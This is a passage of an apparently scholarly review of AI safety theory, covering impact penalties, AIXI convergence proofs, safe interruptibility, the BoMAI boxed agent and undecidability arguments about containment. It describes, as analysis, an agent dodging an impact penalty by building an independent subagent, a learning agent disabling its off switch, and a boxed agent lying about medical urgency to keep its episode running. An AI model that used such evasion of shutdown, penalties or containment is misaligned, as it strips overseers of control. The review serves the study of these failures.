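The inequality is correct, but it doesn't answer the counterexample, because the penalty doesn't keep V_R low. It only compares acting now with pausing for one step. Armstrong, using an idea from a reader called Ofer, showed how an agent can make acting and pausing equally good. Suppose the agent can finish a subagent this turn or, if it pauses, next turn. It programs the subagent to waste one turn if finished this turn, and to start work at once if finished next turn. Either way, the subagent starts work at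 the same moment, so V_R is the same and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent exists, its builder does nothing for ever, as before. At a discount factor of 0.99, the wasted turn reduces the agent's later reward by 1%, which is a small loss in exchange for an unrestricted helper.

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis but doubted that the problem was insurmountable, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to concern design choices that could be fixed. That record is weak evidence that this problem can be fixed too, since each repair gave critics a new formula to examine and none of the repairs so far had solved this problem. Turner acknowledged this as a sign that it was harder.

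The new version also lost a benefit of random auxiliary goals, which give the agent some reason not to wreck things unrelated to its task. Krakovna imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the resulting pandemic doesn't help it design more viruses, the new version penalises the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic. Another critic asked what it means to pursue a goal without becoming better able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips but may not increase production capacity. The critic asked whether the manager could repair broken machines or find a better source of steel. Turner later concluded that penalising an agent for getting better at its own goal was worse than averaging over several goals.

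### Why the experiments did not show the problem

Turner and colleagues ran early tests of AUP in five gridworlds, in which an agent could ruin a crate's position, bump into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then break it, or block a moving pallet. With 30 random auxiliary goals and a planner that looked nine steps ahead, AUP behaved well in all five. In some conditions, five random goals were enough. Relative reachability with the second baseline passed three of the gridworlds, and an ordinary agent passed two.

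A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without the planner, passed four tests but disabled its off switch. It compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which it would still have been running. In a simplified calculation with a discount factor of 0.996, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250.

The next test was SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, called side effects a "large and unsolved problem" and said that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported that AUP worked in SafeLife with just one auxiliary goal, which a small neural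 network had generated from random exploration. The agent's task was to create grey cells or remove red ones, and disturbing green cells counted as a side effect. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
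| Create grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for ordinary accidents, although the researchers tested the agents in their training environments. Raising λ far enough also made the agent stop moving.

These experiments could not have exposed the subagent problem. In the 2019 gridworlds, the agent could only move in four directions or stay still, for at most 20 steps per attempt. It had no way to build or program anything. In SafeLife, it could also create and destroy neighbouring cells. The Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid, so a machine made of cells is possible in principle, but the agent needed millions of steps to learn to place grey cells and was not going to design one. Even if it had designed one, a machine that gained power without disturbing green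 cells would have got a perfect result, because the score counted nothing else.

### Side effects in 2026

Nobody appears to have published an impact measure that closes Armstrong's loophole. Recent work on side effects mostly concerns agents that use computers and tends to rely on outside judgement. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has people compare how well two agents repaired damage, and its written criteria include "side harms" such as downtime or legal risks. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) warns of dangers intrinsic to general-purpose agents working in an imperfect world and provides a software environment for testing them.

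The closest descendant of AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the agent's own prospects with scores from outside evaluators, which can be smaller language models or simple rules:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Here qᵢ is an evaluator's score and a₀ is a cautious fallback, such as deferring to a human. The system picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score for the action. AUP has no principled way to choose λ, so Overman and Bayati adjust it during use. To limit harmful actions to 5%, they raise λ by 0.95 of a fixed step after each harmful action and lower it by 0.05 of that step after each harmless one, so the changes cancel out when 5% of actions are harmful.

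The method provably keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. In tests on software repair, weaker evaluators constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned, and on a set of text games the method greatly reduced ethical violations. The measured rates were close to the targets.

An agent can't lower this penalty just by restricting its own future, because the scores no longer depend on what it could do. But an evaluator still has to recognise the danger when a coding agent starts a second program, which may take only one command. The proof also requires that a high enough λ prevents harm. That is reasonable when the agent is the only source of harm and falls back on a₀. But if the agent has already started an independent program, that program keeps running however high λ is set, even if the agent defers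 to a human at every step.

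## Convergence and optimality proofs for learning agents

Theorems about shutdown, power and side effects mostly describe agents that already know how their world works, but a real machine has to learn this. Theorists often judge learning agents by *convergence proofs*, which show that an agent's predictions or rewards approach the best possible ones as time goes to infinity.

These proofs usually need three conditions, which can be illustrated by a gambler who chooses between two slot machines every day. First, the hypotheses the gambler considers must include the truth. A gambler who assumes the odds are fixed may never work out that one machine pays only on Sundays. Second, the gambler must keep trying both machines, because an unlucky first afternoon could otherwise put them off the better one for good. Third, no pull can do permanent damage, such as bankrupting the gambler.

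Even if all three conditions hold, the proof only describes the agent's behavior in the limit. An agent can behave badly for its first trillion steps and still converge, so a convergence proof alone does not guarantee good behavior during the period in which people will use the agent.

### AIXI and a false theorem about random sequences

The standard subject of such proofs is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it gains experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but theorists use it as a model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The length of a program depends on the programming language (strictly, on the choice of universal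 Turing machine), so there are many versions of AIXI.

AIXI extends Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which combines all computable explanations of a sequence in the same way. Solomonoff proved that if a computable random process generates the sequence, the method's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero.

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi claimed to prove a stronger result, in the 1997 edition of their standard textbook and again in a 2000 paper. They claimed that the predictions converge on every individual sequence that is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense, meaning that it passes every effective test for randomness. Both proofs contained an error, and *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2004) showed that the claim is false for some versions of the method.

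Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample starts from a universal predictor M and builds a sequence one digit at a time. The nth digit is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. By induction, M never gives the first n digits a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, which is the probability that a fair coin would produce them, so the sequence is Martin-Löf random. Hutter and Muchnik then construct a second predictor that favours strings earlier in alphabetical order, and mix it into M with a large weight. The mixture is still universal, but its predictions on this sequence do not converge to ½.

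Solomonoff's own theorem is unaffected. Hutter and Muchnik leave open whether some other universal predictor converges on every random sequence, and they construct a non-universal one that does. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step. The mistake was harmless in practice because the sequences on which prediction fails have zero probability, and some correct theorems about AIXI have been more misleading.

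### A prior that keeps the agent indoors

The choice of language hardly matters for prediction, because it changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no similar guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

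In a small example, an agent lives in a room where it receives a reward of 0.1 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it opened the door and left, it would receive 1 per step. But its prior gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a world that looks the same from inside the room and gives no reward ever again once the agent leaves. The expected reward for leaving is therefore at most 1/21, or about 0.048 per step, which is less than 0.1, so the agent stays. Its observations in the room are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds remain 20 to 1 for ever.

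Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. Their theorem covers any computable policy π and any small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ until the agent departs from π, and then gives zero reward for ever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

An agent with this prior follows π as long as it expects to earn more than ε by doing so. In the room, ε is 1/20. The agent hasn't ruled out any computable environment, so the true environment is among its hypotheses. The second condition fails because the agent doesn't try everything often enough.

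If AIXI, a supposedly ideal agent, earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it stick to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same language as the agent. With a different language, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

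Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged language is unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs translate easily between the chosen language and a standard one doesn't help much. By their bound, for ε = 1/20, an ordinary program needs at most five extra bits to run in the rigged language, and the requirement still leaves open which language should be the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture, so the theorem doesn't depend on including it. Still, the theorem proves only that bad priors exist, and gives no reason to think that designers would pick one by accident.

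### An optimality that every policy has

Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense.

Any rival to the policy "always stay in the room" must leave after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent stays and 0 forever if it leaves. A program can generate this environment because it only has to store a finite history and one action. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't beat the original policy in this sense. The same argument shows that no policy can beat any other.

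Hutter's theorem is correct but establishes nothing specific to AIXI. Its definition of "optimal" doesn't match the usual meaning of the word, because an agent that does nothing also meets the definition.

Leike and Hutter thought only one of the optimality criteria they reviewed, *weak asymptotic optimality*, was both achievable and meaningful. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible one, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. AIXI doesn't meet it, but an agent called BayesExp, which explores more, does. Their table lists the strong version, in which the gap itself shrinks to zero, as impossible, without stating that this applies only to policies that fix one action for each history. A later agent called Inq avoids this limit by exploring at random, and it achieves the strong version under common ways of discounting.

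### Exploring until something breaks

Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, not from where it started. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works out what this means in a world with traps.

Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step while it works, and can pull an unmarked lever. The lever wrecks the agent, which then earns 0 whatever it does. An agent that never pulls the lever earns 0.8 per step forever. But in another computable world, pulling the lever brings 1 per step forever, so an agent that never pulls it falls short by 0.2 at every step. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in both worlds, and it can't tell them apart without pulling the lever, so it has to pull it. In the first world this wrecks the agent, but it still counts as optimal because 0 is the most a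 wrecked agent can earn.

If the lever wrecks the machine only 1% of the time and otherwise does nothing, the agent has to keep pulling it, because there is also a computable world in which the 1,001st pull brings the fortune. Its chance of surviving 1,000 pulls is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

The general theorem assumes that the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever, because an agent that could might have no need to explore. Under this assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent eventually tries every computable course of action that it keeps having the chance to take. Any event that it remains able to cause therefore happens with probability 1. This means the agent either gets destroyed or becomes "incapacitated", the paper's term for losing the ability to get itself destroyed.

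"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the definition supports. Destruction also counts as out of reach if its probability keeps falling towards zero, so an agent that kept making backups of itself could meet the definition while becoming more capable.

The introduction also applies the results to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment", which omits the condition of asymptotic optimality. AIXI excludes no computable environment, yet it may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it, as the paper later notes. Leike and Hutter had treated too little exploration as AIXI's basic problem. Stopping seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

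The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor and rarely needs the mentor's help. This replaces a guarantee about every possible world with a weaker one, and it depends on the mentor knowing which actions to avoid.

### Interruptions that the agent does not learn from

A well-known result about stop buttons also relies on endless exploration. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry in boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns 0. Attempts to carry boxes now earn about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The human only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions have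 changed its task.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if its behavior converges to what would be best with no further interruptions. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented this as a "new angle of attack" on corrigibility.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

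Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the estimated value of the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the agent takes there. If a human forces the agent to take an unrewarding action in s′, Sarsa's estimate goes down and Q-learning's doesn't.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. In the counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can earn a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in one state or 1 per step by going to another, where people may force it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, going there is worth 2 in discounted reward and staying away is worth 1.8. If at least half of the visits end in an interruption, going there is worth less than 1.75, so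 Sarsa learns to stay away. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because it updates its estimates with an action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

The theorems about Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. If people always stopped it at the same point, it would never learn what lies beyond, so it must sometimes ignore the stop button. Under one schedule that the theorems allow, the agent ignores a press at step t with probability c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller c lowers this percentage but slows exploration.

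This fits badly with the reasons for having a button. One of the paper's examples is a robot at the edge of a cliff. If the fall would destroy the robot, the theorem about Q-learning doesn't apply, because a wrecked robot can't return to its earlier states. Another theorem drops this condition and shows that an ideal agent for all deterministic computable environments is safely interruptible in a weaker, average sense. But its proof requires infinitely many uninterrupted exploratory runs. As long as the cliff stays within a few steps, such an agent will eventually walk off it, even if its operator presses the button every time.

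A safely interruptible agent also doesn't prepare for being stopped, much like the indifferent agent of 2015. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should plan its work around them.

The definition has a further problem when several agents learn at once. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't do this when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. When Adam later wants to brake because of snow, he can't do so safely.

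Nobody ever interrupted Bob's car, and Adam's braking is part of that car's environment, so giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. The 2016 definition also refers to an optimal policy, but the optimal policy for one car depends on what the other does.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't refer to optimal policies. It requires that agents still explore everything and that interruptions don't affect how they update their estimates after a given experience. Agents that see everyone's actions can meet this definition with learning rules like Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions can fail to meet it even in a game with a single state, unless they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations. The new definition guarantees less than the old one, since interruptions can still push the group towards one stable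 pattern of behaviour over another.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a mentor with physical confinement. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. BoMAI tries to maximise only the rewards of the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, those rewards are already fixed, and taking over the world wouldn't increase them.

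The paper itself notes that this reasoning works only if the agent believes it. All the agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the operator types in and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. An agent that believed the second hypothesis could gain by persuading the operator to start something outside that would later alter the cell.

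BoMAI's prior is meant to rule this out. It multiplies a hypothesis's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every cell of memory needed to simulate an episode. Simulating the room and the outside world should take more memory than simulating the room alone. The main theorem is that the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

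Two assumptions do most of the work:

- *Prior support.* The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses.
- *Space requirements.* Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the truth does.

The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and the setup requires a room that no information can leave. As evidence for the assumption that modelling the outside world takes extra memory, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but is very different from comparing two detailed models of a person in a room. The assumption could fail if a slightly inaccurate model of the room saved enough memory to fit a crude model of the outside world.

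A strong memory penalty may also delay convergence. Suppose β is ½ and an accurate model of the room takes a billion cells. That model starts out less likely than an equally simple hypothesis that needs no memory, by a factor of 2^1,000,000,000, and the agent needs about a billion bits of evidence to make up the difference. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), acknowledges that it can offer only "informal claims" about what happens before convergence.

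### A prize for objections

Michael Cohen invited criticism in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, before putting the paper anywhere citable. He promised at least $15 per comment or $365 in all, whichever was less. He paid $365 for eight comments, including $180 to Wei Dai for three and $145 to Paul Christiano for another three.

None of the eight appears to have concerned an invalid step in the proof. The largest prize, $120, went to Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants correctly predict the agent's observations. The agent would then come to trust that program as a hypothesis, which would perhaps let the inhabitants exploit the agent later.

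Christiano won $90 for an objection to the original prior, which penalised slow hypotheses instead of ones that use a lot of memory. He argued that a hypothesis could avoid the penalty by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a table. By his estimate, the penalty would then have no effect until the number of episodes exceeded any number that a trillion-bit program could produce. Cohen conceded the point and said he hadn't noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. He put the chance that malign hypotheses would dominate during that time at about one in five, which he considered very high. He changed the prior that May, and by February 2020 he had replaced it with one that penalises memory use, which made two of the original assumptions unnecessary.

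Dai also objected to the word "benign", which the first version used for the agent. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because an operator who rushes to hospital opens the door and ends its rewards. Cohen changed the word to "unambitious". Dai worried, too, that an agent rewarded for pleasing its operator might convince that person of harmful ideas, which could then spread. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, since the agent would have no reason to aim for one, and they did not settle the matter.

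Christiano raised the most fundamental objection, which isn't on the list of winners. He argued that the theorem didn't need the special machinery for dealing with memory cells. Each time the agent acts on a false hypothesis about its memory, it tests that hypothesis, so it can make the mistake only finitely often. Trial and error is therefore enough for the agent to behave well eventually, provided nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. He told Cohen that "the intuitive thing you are aiming at is stronger than what the theorem establishes".

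Cohen answered that his proof makes the agent reject such hypotheses without having to test them. That is an advantage of the design, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem would also hold for an agent that had first tried a thousand times to tamper with its own memory.

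## Proofs that AI cannot be contained, verified or understood

Convergence proofs are usually optimistic because they describe agents that eventually behave well. Other theorems seem to prove that nobody can contain an advanced AI, verify that it is safe, or teach it what people want just by letting it watch them. These pessimistic results also have hidden assumptions. Their mathematics is mostly correct, but people dispute what it implies for real systems.

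### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if a single procedure finishes with the right answer for every program. Otherwise it is *undecidable*. The best-known undecidable question is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program may not settle this, because a program still going after a year could stop a minute later.

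Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If one could, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up their own book and does the reverse.

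Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

### A program that does harm only if another program stops

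Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Suppose a procedure called Harm could tell whether any given program, run on any given input, would harm humans. Take any program T and any input I, and write a program called HaltHarm that does two things:

1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
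2. It then harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops on input I. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore show whether T stops, for any T and I. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program, and that its language has an instruction for harming humans. They conclude that containment is "incomputable".

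The proof about Harm is correct, but the paper uses "containment" in an unusual sense. A containment strategy must stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and let it act otherwise. Leaving the machine switched off for ever would not qualify, because that would also block harmless actions. The paper mentions that people could isolate a superintelligence completely if they gave up its benefits. This is a mismatched definition, since most readers would call a machine in a sealed vault contained.

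Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) called "such containment" impossible in principle in their preprint, but changed this to the more careful "total containment" in the 2021 abstract. News coverage was less careful. Motherboard reported, in an article on the preprint, that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to contain, and the Max Planck Society titled its press release for the 2021 version *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. That headline follows from the theorem only if a result about a perfect test for all programs, with unlimited computation, also holds for any useful test of one program with limited computation.

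### From every program to one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers need to predict only the programs they build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

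Some individual programs are hard to predict. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. But an engineer who wants a safe program has no reason to write this one.

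Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. Their answer has some force, because HaltHarm is itself a single program and no procedure can decide, for every input, whether it does harm. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even if an AI does run them, the argument applies only if what happens in the simulation can determine whether the AI does harm. An AI could run any program in a sandbox and ignore every instruction in it that would affect the outside world.

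Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, found another omitted condition, which is that Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behavior. Alfonseca and colleagues say that by this theorem "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a program) is undecidable, including whether it is intelligent. But having exactly ten internal states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check. Intelligence may depend on more than inputs and outputs. For example, people might not call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer every question. Containment may too, since a machine could briefly write a secret into memory that somebody else can read.

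Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but goes too far in suggesting that the decidability of containment remains open. The HaltHarm argument doesn't use Rice's theorem, and it can be adapted to Fox's definition. A program that runs T without revealing anything, then leaks a secret if T stops, is contained exactly when T runs for ever, so no procedure can decide containment for every program.

### From a perfect test to one that may refuse

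A checker could accept only programs written in a restricted language, which lets them do arithmetic, print results and repeat a block of instructions a fixed number of times. The language has no open-ended loops and no instruction for opening the safe. Every program the checker accepts will therefore stop and leave the safe closed, and the checker can establish this just by reading the code. It rejects many harmless programs, such as one that halves a number until the result is below 1, because that program uses an open-ended loop. The checker doesn't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't classify every program correctly.

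Some real languages work like this. A comment on the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* points out that in Coq, a language for writing proofs, every program that passes the type checker halts.

In the Max Planck press release, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, worries that a containment algorithm would be unusable because people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. A deadline solves this problem. If the algorithm hasn't approved a program within an hour, the program doesn't run, which makes the system less useful but no less safe.

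Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that approves only safe programs must fail to approve some safe ones. One such program searches for proof that the checker has approved it, and does something unsafe if it finds any. Approval would make this program unsafe, so the checker never approves it, and the program therefore never does anything unsafe. Nobody needs such a program, however, and in Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from adversarial cases rather than typical ones. Pérez-Acle therefore proposes the more modest goal of a checkable list that includes every program the checker must allow and none that it must refuse.

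The difficulty also depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can finite evidence expose every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program ever opens the safe, anyone who watches long enough will see it happen. But if a program goes quiet before answering a request or finishing a report, an observer can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow.

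The 2021 paper accepts that approximate tests are possible, but says that even the best would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A checker that can decline to answer can avoid all errors about the programs it accepts, but one that must always answer may not be able to achieve an arbitrarily small error rate. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomised test with at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each program could be turned into a perfect one, which is impossible. A low error rate can therefore only be an average over some collection of programs, and an AI trying to get past the test would look for programs that the test misjudges.

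### From unlimited to limited computation

The halting problem is undecidable only if programs can use unlimited time and memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so a program that runs for more steps than that has repeated a state and will never stop. But even for 1,000 bits, this limit is about 10³⁰¹ steps.

Checking is more practical with a time limit. Running a program in a sandbox for an hour shows whether it opens the safe within an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any prediction that arrives early is wrong. The hour's wait is a small drawback if the harm would show up in the sandbox in that time, but the test doesn't help with an AI whose advice to a government does damage years later.

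Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and propose building AI from components with proven properties, including a guarantee that the system halts. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, and if its input has L bits, one could test all 2ᴸ inputs against a "judge", a function that classifies outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. With 100 bits, that would take about 10³⁰ tests. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. An agent that calls the network in an open-ended loop may never halt, so it also needs something like a step counter to end the loop.

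Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that halts may still be misaligned, and that checking it may take too long. They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if the number of possible inputs is finite, as in the neural network example, but the general statement omits that condition. A counterexample is a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and opens the safe if T has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but it keeps the safe shut on all of them only if T never stops, so deciding whether such programs ever open the safe would solve the halting problem. The output filter doesn't need a finite number of inputs, because it judges one output at a time. Its weakness is the judge, which Melo and colleagues recognise would be difficult to define.

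### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) defends the impossibility results against Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. But an AI that rewrites itself may pass through many configurations, and a lasting guarantee would have to cover them all. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no procedure can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no procedure can tell in general whether a safe system will remain safe after its next self-modification. The paper concludes that only a "narrow" AI, whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting guarantee.

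This again moves from a claim about all systems to a claim about a particular one. Suppose an AI adds a new program to its repertoire every day, but can add only programs that the restricted-language checker accepts, and can't alter the checker. Its behaviour keeps changing, yet it never opens the safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such safeguards as sacrifices, some of which give up generality. That keeps the conclusion true, but partly by treating an AI that accepts only checked changes as less than general, which resembles Lakatos's monster-barring. The theorem doesn't show how useful an AI could be under such restrictions.

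Haider, who also argues that containment is impossible, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. These are very different demands. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its designers can make sure every move is legal.

The undecidability theorems rule out a test that always gives the correct answer about whether an AI system is safe, no matter how the system was built. They don't rule out a proof that a particular system has a particular property, although someone must be able to define the property, and the proof must cover the machine that people actually run.

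### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even a perfect checker would need a description of what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from their behaviour. People make mistakes, however, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), represent the first as a reward function R and the second as a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

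π = p(R).

An observer sees only the policy π. Suppose Alice always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She picks what she wants most |
| Coffee | She picks what she wants least |
| Neither in particular | She picks tea whatever she wants |

Watching Alice for longer or asking her won't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever she does, including how she answers. But a robot that accepted the second explanation would bring her coffee.

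The paper's first result is that behaviour alone can't single out one pair of planner and reward function. A natural response is to choose the simplest pair, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The second result is that this doesn't solve the problem. Any description of the true pair also allows one to calculate π. Adding a short instruction, "reward Alice for doing whatever π prescribes, and assume she maximises her reward", gives a new pair in which she never makes a mistake. If K is the length of the shortest description, then

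K(new pair) ≤ K(true pair) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on how complicated Alice is. Another short instruction reverses both the planner and the reward, which gives an Alice who always fails to get what she wants. The true pair may well be longer than either, because it has to describe her real values and biases as well as her behaviour.

The off-switch game gives the probability that a human allows an action worth U as 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). This formula has the same ambiguity, because it depends only on the ratio U/β. The probability is 88% if U is 10 and β is 5, and also if U is −10 and β is −5. In the second case, the human usually allows actions that they don't want. The off-switch game excludes this possibility by assuming that β is positive, so that people choose the better option more often than not. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions "normative" and argue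 that they can't be inferred from observations alone.

One reader objected that the same argument would apply to physics, where its conclusion seems false. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and simplicity seems to help them find the right division, even though there is a short alternative in which a single "law" generates the entire history from nothing. A defender of the theorem replied that the universe probably does have laws, but people may have no reward function in their heads that they are trying to maximise. If so, the problem is worse than the theorem implies, because there is no true pair to find.

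A more practical reply is that modest assumptions about people may be enough to learn their preferences, and the paper recommends simple ones. If people usually choose what they want when the choice is easy, and usually mean what they say, the first explanation of Alice's tea becomes much more likely than the others. The theorem rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not learning them with such assumptions or predicting behaviour without them. Some cases would remain difficult even with these assumptions. If Alice eats cake every evening and regrets it every morning, somebody still has to decide whether the eating or the regret is the mistake.

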